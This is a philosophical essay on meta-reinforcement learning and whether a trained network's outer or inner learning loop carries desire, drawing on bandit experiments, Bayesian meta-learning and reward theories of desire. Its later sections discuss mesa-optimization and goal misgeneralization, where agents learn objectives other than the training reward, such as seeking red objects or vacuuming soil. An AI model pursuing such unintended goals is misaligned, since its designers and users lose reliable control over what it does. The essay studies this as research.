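An idealized example gives a sense of how different the two effects of a reward are. One lever pays 1 with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25, and at the start each lever is equally likely to be the better one. Suppose the learner knows all this and reasons perfectly. It pulls the left lever and gets a reward. The left lever would have paid with probability 0.75 if it were the better one and 0.25 if it were the worse one, so the probability that it is better is now

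(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.75

and the expected payoff of another pull on the left is

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

A second reward on the left raises these numbers again:

| Rewards so far, all on the left | Probability that left is better | Expected payoff, left | Expected payoff, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Two | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

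If the third pull on the left pays nothing, the probability falls back to 0.75. The first reward exceeded the expected payoff by 0.5 and raised it by 0.125, a learning rate of a quarter. The second exceeded it by 0.375 and raised it by 0.075, a learning rate of a fifth. The ideal learner gives each further reward less weight because it is already fairly sure which lever is better.

Wang and colleagues trained networks on this kind of bandit in 2016. With their weights frozen, the networks lost about as little reward as the Gittins index, the optimal method for independent levers. The ideal learner is therefore a reasonable guide to how such a network behaves, although good performance alone doesn't show that the network computes these probabilities.

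If the first reward instead acted only through a learning rate of 0.00005, and the expected payoff were a single entry in a table, that payoff would rise from 0.5 to 0.500025. It would take more than 5,700 rewards in a row to reach 0.625, which the ideal learner reaches after one.

This comparison is rough because the 0.00005 sets the size of a step in each weight, whereas the quarter and the fifth are fractions of an error in expected payoff. A network with 48 LSTM units has over 9,000 recurrent weights, and many small changes to them can add up to a larger change in its output. But each update covers a whole stretch of steps, so a single reward accounts for only part of it. The amount of training is a safer measure of how slow the outer loop is. In the simulation that used this rate, the agent trained for 40,000 episodes of 200 trials each, or eight million trials. The trained network then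 needed only a few trials to respond to a change in the payoffs.

### How the learned procedure differs from the training algorithm

That simulation copies an experiment in which Behrens and colleagues had people choose between two options. The better option was rewarded with a steady probability of 0.75 for half of each episode. In the other half, the options had reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which swapped every 25 trials. Both the people and the frozen network learned faster in the volatile half. The network's learning rate rose and fell within a single episode here, whereas in the 2016 experiments it differed between episodes.

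About 37 percent of the network's units tracked how volatile the payoffs were. When Wang and Kurth-Nelson suppressed the two units that tracked volatility most closely, the network learned more slowly in the volatile period, so these units evidently helped to set the learning rate. This rate describes the network's behaviour. As in 2016, the researchers inferred it from the network's choices, this time ten at a time, and no single number in the network corresponds to η in the training algorithm. Tuzsus and colleagues also found that their networks tended to repeat earlier choices, whether or not those choices had been rewarded, more than people did. A rule that only adjusts values after each reward would not capture this tendency.

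The learned procedure can also change the value of an option the agent has not just tried. The ideal bandit learner does this when a reward on the left lowers the expected reward on the right. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues observed something similar in monkeys that earned juice by looking at a target. The target appeared on the left or the right, only one side earned juice, and the rewarded side switched from time to time. Once a monkey had discovered the switch on one side, its dopamine neurons responded differently the next time a target appeared on the other side, where it had not yet experienced the change.

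Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained their agent on this task for 100,000 short episodes, froze it and calculated its prediction errors, which showed the same effect. The forecast V comes from the network, whose activity tracks which side currently gives reward, so one surprising outcome changes the forecast for both sides. The match is incomplete, because the dopamine neurons responded less strongly to the inferred change than to the experienced one and the agent's errors did not show this difference. Wang and Kurth-Nelson reply that recordings from a different brain region, in other animals doing the same task, fit the agent better.

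Harry Harlow's 1949 experiment with monkeys is a striking example of fast learning. Harlow showed a monkey two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered some food. The monkey chose one, and Harlow shuffled their positions before the next trial. After six trials, he replaced them with two new objects. At first the monkeys learned slowly with every new pair. After a lot of practice, they still had to guess on the first trial with a new pair, but they chose correctly from then on.

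In the simulated version, the agent sees two photographs on a screen and selects one by turning its view towards it. One photograph always brings a reward of 1 and the other −1. When tested with frozen weights on photographs it had never seen, the trained agent also chose almost perfectly from the second trial onward. If its first choice brings −1, it has to choose the other photograph next, even though that one has never brought it any reward. In a further test, Wang and Kurth-Nelson replaced the unrewarded photograph with a new one on every trial. Avoiding the photograph that had brought −1 no longer helped, but the agent did just as well.

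Only 14 of the 50 trained networks reached top performance, and the reported learning curves are averages over those 14. The result therefore shows that this kind of training can produce one-trial learning, but not that it usually does. Some failures may have had little to do with learning from reward, since the agent also had to process images and keep its view on a cross before each choice. In the 2016 version of the experiment, two stacked LSTMs succeeded in 43 percent of runs, compared with 26 percent for a single LSTM.

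On a two-step planning task, too, the frozen agent behaved as if it had a model of the task, although its training algorithm uses none.

### Common mistakes

The reward that the network receives as an input is an observation, like the sight of a lever. Wang and Kurth-Nelson note that any signal closely correlated with reward, such as the taste of juice, could replace it. The training signal is a separate copy of the reward, which goes to the training algorithm. When Wang and colleagues removed the network's reward input, performance fell to chance even though the training algorithm still received reward.

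Reward can also drive learning in the inner loop alone. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) describes a method from Lee and colleagues that trains a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, by giving it correct answers instead of rewards. The trained network still learns from rewards in its input. Since its outer loop doesn't learn from reward, only the inner loop would be a candidate for carrying desire under a learning-based theory.

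In the juice simulation, Wang and Kurth-Nelson calculated the frozen network's prediction errors from the agent's outputs, and no part of the network received them. The errors' resemblance to dopamine activity is good evidence that the network's forecasts contain knowledge of the task, but not that the errors taught the frozen network anything. Wang and Kurth-Nelson did build one variant, for simulating dopamine stimulation, that receives the prediction error as an input in place of the reward. In that variant, the error affects later choices even when the weights are frozen.

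People can also credit the inner loop with things that the outer loop learned. In a DeepMind blog post with the same title as the paper, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) suggest that the prefrontal cortex learns the structure of rules from information in dopamine rather than through slow changes to its connections. This doesn't fit their own simulations very well. The agent learned the rule of Harlow's task, that one of the two photographs is always rewarded, through slow weight changes over many thousands of episodes. Early in training, it could not learn a new pair in one trial. Once its weights are frozen, the network uses reward to learn which photograph in the current pair is rewarded.

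*Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes the fast learning procedure as separate from the slow one. It is separate in that it keeps working after the weight updates stop, but the weights still determine how a given reward affects the network's activity, as another of the 2016 experiments shows. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on bandits whose two payout probabilities always added up to 1 and others on bandits whose levers were unrelated. The first group did better than the second on bandits of the first kind but worse on unrelated levers, presumably because they still treated a payoff on one lever as evidence that the other was less likely to pay out.

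## Judging the outer loop

In their reward theory, Arpaly and Schroeder define a reward as something that triggers a particular kind of learning. This seems to favour the outer loop, where reward changes the network's connections. But they had brains in mind, so any verdict about the two loops applies their definition to a case they did not discuss.

### The case for the outer loop

According to Pober, the reward system records how rewarding different kinds of things are, and a prediction error raises or lowers those values. This makes the behaviour that led to the reward more or less likely in future. The outer loop's update has close counterparts to both effects, since it corrects the forecast and changes the policy.

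Arpaly and Schroeder's everyday example of reward learning is someone who has learned to speak more in class, and so has acquired a lasting tendency. A network that moves to the left lever after a payoff, but keeps no trace of this when the bandit ends, seems only to have gained information. A defender of the outer loop can therefore argue that only the weight changes are reward learning in the intended sense, and that the inner loop is more like perception or inference.

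The outer loop also does well on the persistence test. Schroeder describes a standing desire as a lasting organization of the reward system. The closest match in the outer loop is the link between the environment's reward function and the prediction error. This link stays the same throughout training, while the hidden state is reset for each bandit. The weights also survive the reset, but this is weaker evidence because they contain skills too.

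The argument from the brain is more direct. Schroeder locates desire in the midbrain dopamine system, and in Wang and Kurth-Nelson's model dopamine drives the outer loop. If both are right, human desires are states of the outer loop. But Schroeder chose the dopamine system partly because it also influences current action and normally causes pleasure, and the artificial agent's error signal does neither. The argument therefore extends to artificial networks only if dopamine's role in learning is what matters for desire.

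### When a desire can no longer teach

Wang and colleagues' networks kept finding the better lever after their weights were frozen. If desire required the outer loop to be running, the networks would have had no desires while doing this.

One reply is that a desire can be intact while something blocks its effect on learning. Someone who cannot form new memories may still want tea, although they will learn nothing from drinking it. Schroeder's definition allows this, because it requires only that representations of the tea would contribute to a reward signal if they occurred. Pober adds that such an organization is not a disposition, though it may underlie one. The organization could therefore persist without its usual effects.

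How well this reply works depends on how the engineer freezes the network. If the engineer sets the learning rate to zero, as Wang and colleagues did, a program can still calculate the prediction errors and the corresponding weight changes, then multiply those changes by zero. The reward signal would exist but have no effect, much as when experimenters block an animal's dopamine receptors. If the engineer instead copies the weights to another machine without the training program, nothing computes a prediction error. The closest human case is then a person who has lost the dopamine system itself, and on Schroeder's theory that person no longer has intrinsic desires.

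Amnesia is an imperfect comparison even for the first kind of freezing, because it leaves much of a person's reward learning intact. People who cannot remember new events can often still acquire habits through reward.

### Evolution and fitness

Natural selection, like the outer loop, is a slow process that uses feedback to produce fast learners. If such a process carried the desires of the learners it produced, animals would desire evolutionary fitness. They seem to desire food, warmth and company instead.

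Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, simulated how the two can come apart. Each of their agents learns during its life from a reward function r, and a separate fitness function F then scores its whole life history, h. The best reward function, r*, is the one that gives the highest average fitness over the environments, E, in which the agent might find itself:

r* = argmax_r E_{E} [ F(h) ]

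In one experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating ended its hunger for a single step, and each step without hunger added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and this one did best:

| State of the agent | Fitness gained | Reward |
|---|---|---|
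| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent received 0.04 less reward if it was also thirsty, although thirst didn't directly affect fitness. Every reward function that outperformed the best one based only on fitness included some penalty of this kind. But if the reward for not being thirsty was too high, the agents didn't eat often enough.

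A second experiment put the food in closed boxes. In one condition, food appeared only in the second half of an agent's 20,000-step life. The best reward function favoured opening boxes, so the agents learned to open them while they were still empty and could get the food as soon as it appeared.

If the reward theory applies to these agents at all, they desired relief from thirst and the opening of boxes but not fitness, because only the first two drove their learning. Perhaps the training reward in meta-reinforcement learning plays the same role as fitness, shaping what the network desires without being something it desires.

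A defender of the outer loop can reply that dopamine learning belongs to the animal and happens during its life. Singh and colleagues stress that animals generate their reward signals internally, for example in the dopamine system. Three nested processes would shape the kind of brain that Wang and Kurth-Nelson describe. Evolution settles what is rewarding, dopamine changes the connections over a lifetime, and prefrontal activity adapts within a task. The outer loop is the middle process, which corresponds to the learning that Singh and colleagues' agents did during their lives, not to the search for a good reward function. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* similarly attributes the reward functions and learning algorithms to evolution, and human intelligence to learning within a lifetime.

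Evolution also differs from the outer loop in that selection changes which individuals exist, and no individual learns from its own fitness. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) describes a simulation in which agents inherit a reward function from a parent and reproduce or die depending on their age and energy. No central program ranks them, so nothing in the simulation receives fitness as a signal. Evolution therefore fails the learning test, while the outer loop can pass because it changes the same network throughout.

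This is a good reply for animals. Whether it works for an artificial agent depends on what counts as the agent's life. The same network exists throughout training, which suggests that training is part of its life. But if each life lasts only from one reset of the hidden state to the next, training spans many lives, as evolution does.

### Where the agent ends

Even if training takes place during the agent's life, the training procedure may not be part of the agent. Juechems and Summerfield describe a "reward paradox" in *Where does value come from?* In machine learning, a researcher writes the reward function and the agent receives the reward through a dedicated channel, but an animal that tastes an apple has to determine for itself how good the taste is. The animal's reward function therefore belongs to the animal, whereas a bandit-playing network's reward function and the procedure that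 turns reward into weight changes both belong to the experimenter's program.

One possible answer is to draw the agent's boundary more widely. Singh and colleagues divide an organism into a part that learns and an internal environment that supplies this part with rewards. On this picture, an animal's rewards also come from outside the learner, but from inside the organism. By analogy, the artificial agent could be the whole system of network, reward function and training program.

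*Discovering agents* draws roughly this boundary, on the grounds that an agent adapts when the effects of its actions change. If someone modified a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would go on operating it as before, but the thermostat's designers would have designed it differently had they known. The thermostat therefore counts as an agent only when taken together with its design process. Similarly, the reinforcement learning training process is an agent, but the frozen policy generally is not. If only agents have desires, this supports the view that the outer loop carries desire.

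Meta-trained networks complicate this argument because they adapt with their weights frozen. If two levers swap payoffs, so that pulling each one has a different effect, a suitably trained network changes its choices. By the standard of *Discovering agents*, the network should have some agency, at least for the kinds of change it encountered in training. Calling it an "agent" doesn't settle the matter. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* recommends calling a trained system a "policy", because the word "agent" assumes that it is one.

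The wider boundary also has a drawback. An engineer can detach the training program without affecting what the network does next. An animal's dopamine system is harder to detach because, on Schroeder's account, it also helps to produce movement. If the desires belong to the network and the training program together, the network that people go on to use is only part of what had them. This position is consistent, but it attributes desires to training runs rather than to the trained systems whose behaviour we might want to explain.

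### Reward without a desire for reward

In 2022 Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target, meaning that training by reward does not in general produce a system whose main aim is reward. *Two notions of a goal* and *When is reward ever the optimization target* discuss this argument. Turner's argument applies to policy-gradient methods, which include the actor-critic algorithm in Wang and Kurth-Nelson's agent.

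In the part of the update that changes the policy, δ∇log π, reward affects only δ for a given action in a given situation. δ is a single number that determines whether the action becomes more or less likely, and by how much. Which connections change depends on ∇log π, and therefore on what the network was computing when it acted. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. If the robot's network was keeping track of the rubbish and the bin, the updates strengthen those computations, but they do not automatically give the robot the aim of getting the button pressed. Turner adds that selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies it, so a network that pursues clean floors may do as well in training as one that pursues reward.

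This doesn't refute the reward theory, because the theory doesn't imply that creatures desire reward as such. When Juan's partner smiles at him, he wants her approval, not a burst of dopamine. Applied to the outer loop, the theory implies that the robot and its training program together desire rubbish in the bin, since that triggers the learning.

Turner's argument does create a different difficulty, because the trained network may not pursue what triggered the learning. If every bin in training was red, the robot might have learned to carry rubbish to red objects. On the outer-loop view, the combined system would still desire rubbish in the bin, even if it kept putting rubbish into red letterboxes. Arpaly and Schroeder already accept that people can have desires that have never moved them to act, as Marge supposedly did before she tasted frog legs, but it is harder to accept that a system's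 desires might have so little to do with its behaviour.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a counterclaim by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The two positions need not conflict if they concern different algorithms. A program that searches possible plans for the one with the highest predicted reward aims at reward in a clear sense, but a policy-gradient network may not do any such search.

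Meta-reinforcement learning complicates Turner's argument in another way. The robot's network may have no information about reward, but a meta-trained network receives reward as an input, and the outer loop strengthens computations that use it. This removes one obstacle to acquiring reward as an aim. Language models can also know about reward before their reward training begins. The meta-trained network may still use reward only as evidence about which lever is better, as a cook uses a thermometer without wanting high readings for their own sake.

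### Causing a desire and being one

If Turner is right, the outer loop might explain why a network has a certain desire without being that desire. Dretske's (2004) distinction between triggering and structuring causes, in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, makes this idea more precise. A triggering cause is an event that comes before an effect and regularly leads to it. A structuring cause is whatever makes the triggering cause have that effect. When someone moves a computer mouse, the movement triggers the cursor's movement, and the computer's hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

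Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, gives the example of a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is the work of the electrician who connected the thermostat to the heater rather than to, say, the washing machine. In a bandit-playing network, an unrewarded pull may trigger a switch to the other lever, and the structuring cause is the outer loop's long series of weight updates, which made the network respond this way. The electrician's work is not a state of the thermostat, which might suggest that the outer loop's work is not a desire of the network.

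This conclusion is premature on Dretske's own theory of desire. As Ludwig explains it, Dretske identifies a "pure desire" for a result with a tendency to build connections between internal states and movements. A creature with such a desire tends to link an internal state that indicates a certain condition to a movement that brings about the result in that condition. A thirsty rat, for instance, desires water if getting water tends to connect its perception of a bar with pressing the bar. In reward training, the outer loop is what tends to build such links, so on this theory it would be a good candidate for the desire itself. Freezing the weights leaves the links in place but removes the tendency to build new ones through weight changes.

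Ludwig objects that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires are not about the distant past. If you became convinced that someone had come into existence five minutes ago, you would still explain what they did by citing what they wanted. Similarly, an engineer could in principle write a file of weights by hand that happened to match those of a trained network. The two networks would make the same choices for the same immediate reasons, but only one would have a history of reward learning. If the left lever's payoff attracts one of them, it presumably attracts the other too.

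Ludwig also objects that a belief does not lead to any fixed movement. The belief that someone has insulted you may lead you to return the insult, plan revenge or do nothing, depending on what else you believe and want. Simple reinforcement links an internal state to a particular movement, and Ludwig doubts that anything coherent could replace it in Dretske's theory. Meta-reinforcement learning seems to provide at least a modest example of such a replacement. Reward training makes the effect of the network's record of a failed pull depend on its other states, so a missing reward can lead it to pull either lever next, depending on which lever failed and what happened earlier. This is still far from the flexibility of human beliefs, but it makes the outer loop look less like the desire and more like the source of a system that can direct its own behaviour.

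In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) develops Dretske's ideas into an account of agency that covers systems that have stopped learning. On this account, an agent produces some of its outputs because of a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. Such a process uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function is to promote some form of feedback over a whole episode. A system that learns to play a video game from its score qualifies, because it has to learn which moves lead to positions where it can score later. An image classifier that learns from correct labels does not, because its outputs don't affect which image comes next.

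Butlin considers two views of agency that disagree about whether a system is still an agent once training stops. On the first, agency is the capacity to learn to act in this way, so an untrained system is already an agent and a frozen one no longer is. On the second, an agent is something that performs actions, and actions are outputs with the right kind of history, so a system becomes an agent gradually as it learns and remains one when frozen. Butlin prefers the second view, partly because it lets a system's history determine what counts as success for it.

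Butlin writes about agency and goals, not desire, but the same view would give a defender of the outer loop a better answer to the problem of frozen weights. A frozen network could keep its desires because the outer loop once shaped it. But the outer loop would then be part of what makes something a desire, and no longer the desire itself. The engineer's handwritten copy would also lack desires, at least until it had learned something in the right way. Butlin accepts the same conclusion about agency for a "swampman", a perfect replica of an adult human that emerges from a swamp by chance.

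Butlin denies that systems for solving bandit problems are generally agents, since a pull does not change the environment and the system need not exploit the effects of its outputs on later inputs. The network that Wang and colleagues trained on eleven levers does exploit those effects. It gives up reward on its first pull to find out where the good lever is, and the outer loop trained it to do so by crediting that pull with the rewards that followed. It should therefore count as an agent, even when frozen. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) also argues that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead may act for reasons. Wang and Kurth-Nelson's frozen agent behaved as if it had a model in the two-step planning task, but that alone does not establish that it searched ahead.

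Butlin explains an agent's actions by their contribution to greater reward, which appears to conflict with Turner. But Butlin uses "goal" in a historical sense, not to mean something a person has in mind when acting. A network could have greater reward as its goal in this sense while now pursuing something else. Those who identify desires with what currently guides a system's choices would then have to look for them in the trained network.

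## Judging the inner loop

After Wang and colleagues froze their networks' weights, only the inner loop still learned from reward. If those networks had desires, and if desire requires ongoing reward learning, the inner loop must have carried them.

Timing also favours the inner loop. Pober's main argument for the revised theory was that a desire has to be active before the desired thing arrives. The outer loop computes its prediction errors only after many steps, whereas the inner loop's activity carries information about the levers' values while the network is choosing. Pober does not discuss meta-reinforcement learning, so this application of the theory is not Pober's own.

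### The four tests

Two things in a bandit-playing network might count as desires. One is its preference for a particular lever, which forms during an episode. The other is its tendency to pursue payoffs on every bandit, which it already has when the episode begins.

The preference for a lever passes the action test. If an experimenter replaced the hidden state of a frozen network that had been winning on the right with one from an episode of wins on the left, the network would start pulling the left lever.

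The learning test is harder to apply. If any internal change that carries information about a reward counts as a signal, the inner loop passes, because each payoff changes the hidden state. Schroeder meant something narrower, a reward signal broadcast to much of the brain. Wang and Kurth-Nelson did not build such a signal into the standard version of their network. Training may have produced one anyway, but we could not tell from the network's choices alone.

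A payoff can be a cue for more payoffs. In the bandit worked by hand earlier, a first win on the left raised the expected payoff there from 0.5 to 0.625. A trained network's activity shows similar rises, so the inner loop seems to pass the expectation test. But the frozen network doesn't use its value output, so the expectation that matters must be in the activity that selects the pull.

The case that the inner loop carries desire is weakest on persistence. In the simulated Harlow task, the network retains information about which photograph is rewarded while neither is on the screen, so its preference lasts while the photograph is absent. But a reset erases that preference and leaves only the general tendency to pursue rewards, which depends on the weights.

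### Reward as evidence about the task

These results depend on the assumption that a payoff is a reward for the inner loop. But it may be only information, like the reading on the cook's thermometer. The mathematics of meta-learning gives this objection considerable support.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why training on many tasks should produce a system that behaves like an ideal Bayesian reasoner, one that starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates it correctly on every observation. Their simplest case is prediction. In each training episode, a program picks a task θ at random and shows the network a sequence of outcomes from it, but never reveals θ. The network therefore can't specialize in one task. Over all the training sequences that begin with the same history, the next outcome occurs with this probability:

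P(next | history) = Σ_θ P(θ | history) · P(next | θ, history)

A network that minimizes its average prediction loss has to output the average of the predictions for each task, weighted by how probable that task is given the history. It then behaves as if it were applying Bayes' rule, although nobody programmed the rule into it.

Take a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start. The formula then reduces to

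P(heads) = (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

The predicted probability of heads starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 after one head and returns to 1/2 if a tail follows. It depends only on the counts of heads and tails, so heads-tails and tails-heads should leave the predictor in the same state. Ortega and colleagues trained a predictor with 20 LSTM cells on sequences of ten tosses. When they plotted its memory states, the plot closely resembled the grid of counts that the theory predicts.

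Nobody would say that this coin predictor wants heads. Yet an ideal bandit player with independent levers needs only the same sort of record, a count of wins and losses on each lever. If the inner loop treats a win the way the predictor treats a head, it is hard to see why only one of them should involve desire.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested how well the theory fits real networks. They chose ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandit tasks for which they could calculate the ideal behaviour, and trained ten networks on each task. The networks' predictions were virtually indistinguishable from the ideal ones, and on the bandit tasks the networks earned almost exactly as much as the ideal player.

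They also compared the systems' internal workings. They treated each system as a machine that changes state with each input, and looked for a way to translate one machine's states into the other's that preserved both the transitions and the outputs. Translating the network's states into the ideal reasoner's worked very well. The reverse translation often got the outputs wrong, probably because the networks keep distinctions that the ideal reasoner discards. For example, a network may end up in different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads.

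This is good evidence that the networks keep the information a Bayesian would need, but weaker evidence about how they use it. On the bandit tasks, even untrained networks' states translated well, because a random recurrent network already keeps a trace of all its past inputs. The tasks were also small enough to solve exactly, and Mikulik and colleagues expect a match only where training reaches the ideal policy.

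### Leaving the lever that just paid

The objection is clearest when winning on a lever is a reason to leave it. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) applies the Bayesian account to sources whose statistics change abruptly. A bandit can also change this way. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing. After each win, the reward moves to the other lever with probability 0.9. After a loss, it stays where it is.

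A simple value learner keeps one number for each lever, starts both at 0.5 and always pulls the lever with the higher number. It pulls left and wins. With a learning rate of 0.5, the new value of the left lever is

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75

The learner's estimate for the right lever is still 0.5, so it stays on the left, where it now has a one-in-ten chance of winning. A network that has trained on many such bandits and come close to the ideal policy goes to the right lever, where its chance is nine in ten.

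| After a win on the left | Left | Right | Next pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple value learner's estimates | 0.75 | 0.5 | Left |
| Actual chance of a payoff | 0.1 | 0.9 | |
| Well-trained network's estimates | 0.1 | 0.9 | Right |

If the ideal player loses after switching, the payoff must have stayed where it was, so the player switches back and wins on the next pull. It therefore needs 1.1 pulls per win on average and wins about 91 percent of the time. The value learner stays put after every win. Even if it always switched after a loss, it would need 1.9 pulls per win on average, so it can win at most about 53 percent of the time.

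Reward learning is supposed to make rewarded behaviour more likely, but after a win, the trained network is less likely to pull the same lever again. A light that came on above the lever about to give a reward would guide the network just as well, and we wouldn't call that light a reward.

### What is left of the inner loop's case

The switching example shows that the network uses payoffs as evidence, but it doesn't show that payoffs function only as evidence. Someone picking berries leaves a bush once it is bare. Each berry is evidence that fewer are left, but it is also what the person wants. After leaving the left lever, the network chooses the lever that will probably give a payoff, whereas the coin predictor does nothing to make the coin land heads.

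The example also somewhat understates what reward learning can do, because its value learner is so crude. If the learner kept a separate value for "left, just after a win on the left", ordinary prediction errors would eventually teach it to switch. The trained network switches after the first win of the episode because the outer loop has already taught it the pattern.

Inference also does not rule out a reward system, since the two seem to work together in animals. Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016) report in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors in a common framework* that dopamine neurons in rats respond to the inferred value of cues that have never accompanied a reward. In *Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty*, Gershman explains several puzzling features of dopamine activity by assuming that Bayesian beliefs about cues and outcomes shape the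 prediction error. If inference disqualified a process from being reward learning, the system that Schroeder identifies with desire might not count as reward learning either.

Still, the objection weakens the case that the inner loop carries desire. Ortega and colleagues describe the ideal agent as always choosing the action with the highest expected sum of future rewards. For this agent, reward is therefore both evidence about the task and the quantity to be maximized. The inner loop's learning accounts for reward's role as evidence, but it is less clear that it accounts for the maximizing.

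Suppose an engineer trains two networks on the same bandits with the same inputs, but reverses the sign of the number sent to the second network's training algorithm. Both networks must learn which lever yields more, and they could keep identical tallies, but the first would then pull that lever and the second would avoid it. Mikulik and colleagues describe a recurrent network by two functions, g for updating the hidden state and f for producing the output. The two networks could share g, which does the learning, and differ only in f, which turns what they have learned into pulls. For the second network, an input of 1 is not a reward in any useful sense, although its inner loop learns from that input just as well.

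Payoffs are therefore attractive to the first network because of f, which the outer loop shaped and which stays the same throughout the episode. The inner loop adds the information that the left lever is the one to pull. The resulting preference for the left lever does guide behaviour, but it looks like an instrumental desire, and the inner loop did not learn the pursuit of payoffs behind it.

Attitudes to risk suggest a similar division. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that a Bayes-optimal agent cares only about average return, so it is indifferent between a sure 0.5 and an even chance of 1 or nothing. The paper also describes changes to meta-training that make agents sensitive to risk and to gaps in their knowledge. Two agents could then have seen the same payoffs and still choose differently. But the line between belief and desire may not be sharp here. Ortega and colleagues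 suggest producing such sensitivity by changing how often each task occurs in training, depending on how well the agent does on it. If training overrepresents the tasks an agent does badly on, its later caution could be a dislike of risk or pessimism about which task it faces.

### What would the desire be for?

If the inner loop does carry some kind of desire, it may be unclear what that desire is for. Any close correlate of reward could serve as the network's reward input, and Ortega and colleagues often leave out a separate reward input because the agent's last action and observation already imply the reward. If a network sees a lamp light up at every payoff and gets no other information about reward, its desire might be for the lamp to light up, for the payoff, or for whatever the designers meant the payoff to represent.

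Behaviour in training can't settle what an agent wants. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an environment where pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. An agent that wants the lamp on and an agent that wants to press the button behave identically. The timing of the reward shows that the lamp earns it, but the outer loop selects agents by their behaviour, so it can't favour either agent.

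An experimenter can try to separate the candidates after training, for instance by lighting the lamp without a payoff. This works only if the network has another way to detect payoffs. If the lamp is its only evidence of them, the network will carry on as before, just as it would if it wanted payoffs and wrongly took the light as a sign of one.

One could instead appeal to the training history and say that the desire is for payoffs, because the outer loop reinforced responses to the lamp only when they led to payoffs. This answer is definite, but it makes the content of the inner loop's desire depend on the outer loop.

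The choice also depends on what reward is. de Font-Reaulx contrasts the nativist view that reward consists of signals from innate reinforcers, such as food and harm, with the view that reward is achieving goals a person has acquired, such as fairness or the well-being of one's children. The nativist view suggests looking for a fixed input channel. A bandit network has one, but the network with the reversed training signal shows that such a channel need not carry anything attractive. The goal-based view fits the inner loop better, if the network has acquired a goal and can register when it achieves it.

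### Goals that differ from the training reward

That goal might not be the one the designers rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective that it represents explicitly. If training produces a network that does this, they call the network a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective. The base objective is the one that training uses, which is usually the expected reward. On the simplifying assumption that the network finds the best policy for its own objective, the two are related as follows:

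θ* = argmax_θ E[ O_base(π_θ) ], where π_θ = argmax_π E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]

Training selects the weights θ whose policy π_θ scores best on the base objective. It does not compare mesa-objectives directly, so it can produce a policy with any mesa-objective that leads to the right behaviour in training. For example, a cleaning robot that aims to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner would clean floors well, but it would also vacuum up the soil from a potted plant if it found one.

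Another of their examples resembles the robot with the red bins. An agent that gets a reward for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red, may learn to seek red things instead. A meta-trained agent has an advantage because it receives reward as an input. If the rewarded colour varied in training, the agent can try a red object, notice that it gets no reward and look elsewhere. But if every door in every training maze was red, checking never earned the agent more reward, so the outer loop did not reinforce it.

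Suppose such an agent keeps going to red objects while its reward input stays at zero. Its pursuit of red passes the action test, and also the persistence test, because it survives every reset. It probably passes the expectation test too, since the value output learned to predict reward in training mazes where red objects brought it. It fails the learning test unless reaching a red object also drives what the agent learns within the episode. Under the action-based theory, this agent would have a desire for red objects, but it would be strange to locate that desire in the inner loop, which neither produced it nor corrects it.

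Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason to expect this pattern. Working out during a task what leads to reward takes computation, and training can reduce it by building in aims that have reliably been correlated with reward. This helps only if the correlation is stable, so a network's more lasting aims would tend to concern whatever stays the same across its training tasks, while the inner loop handles what varies.

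"Risks from Learned Optimization" singles out the networks of Wang and colleagues and of Duan and colleagues as the existing research that seemed closest to producing mesa-optimizers. In one respect this supports the inner loop's case, because once training ends, a mesa-optimizer's actions depend on its own objective, not on the training reward. But whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in without searching for ways to do so, which is why it isn't an optimizer. The state machines that Mikulik and colleagues describe could likewise play a bandit perfectly with no search and no explicit objective, because the outer loop would already have fixed which arm to pull for each tally of results. None of the four tests requires an explicit objective, so a network can pass them without being a mesa-optimizer.

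### Prediction errors and their correlates

The learning test left open whether the inner loop contains a signal that drives its learning. Researchers could look for units whose activity correlates with the prediction error, but they would need a criterion for deciding whether that activity is itself a prediction error or only correlates with one.

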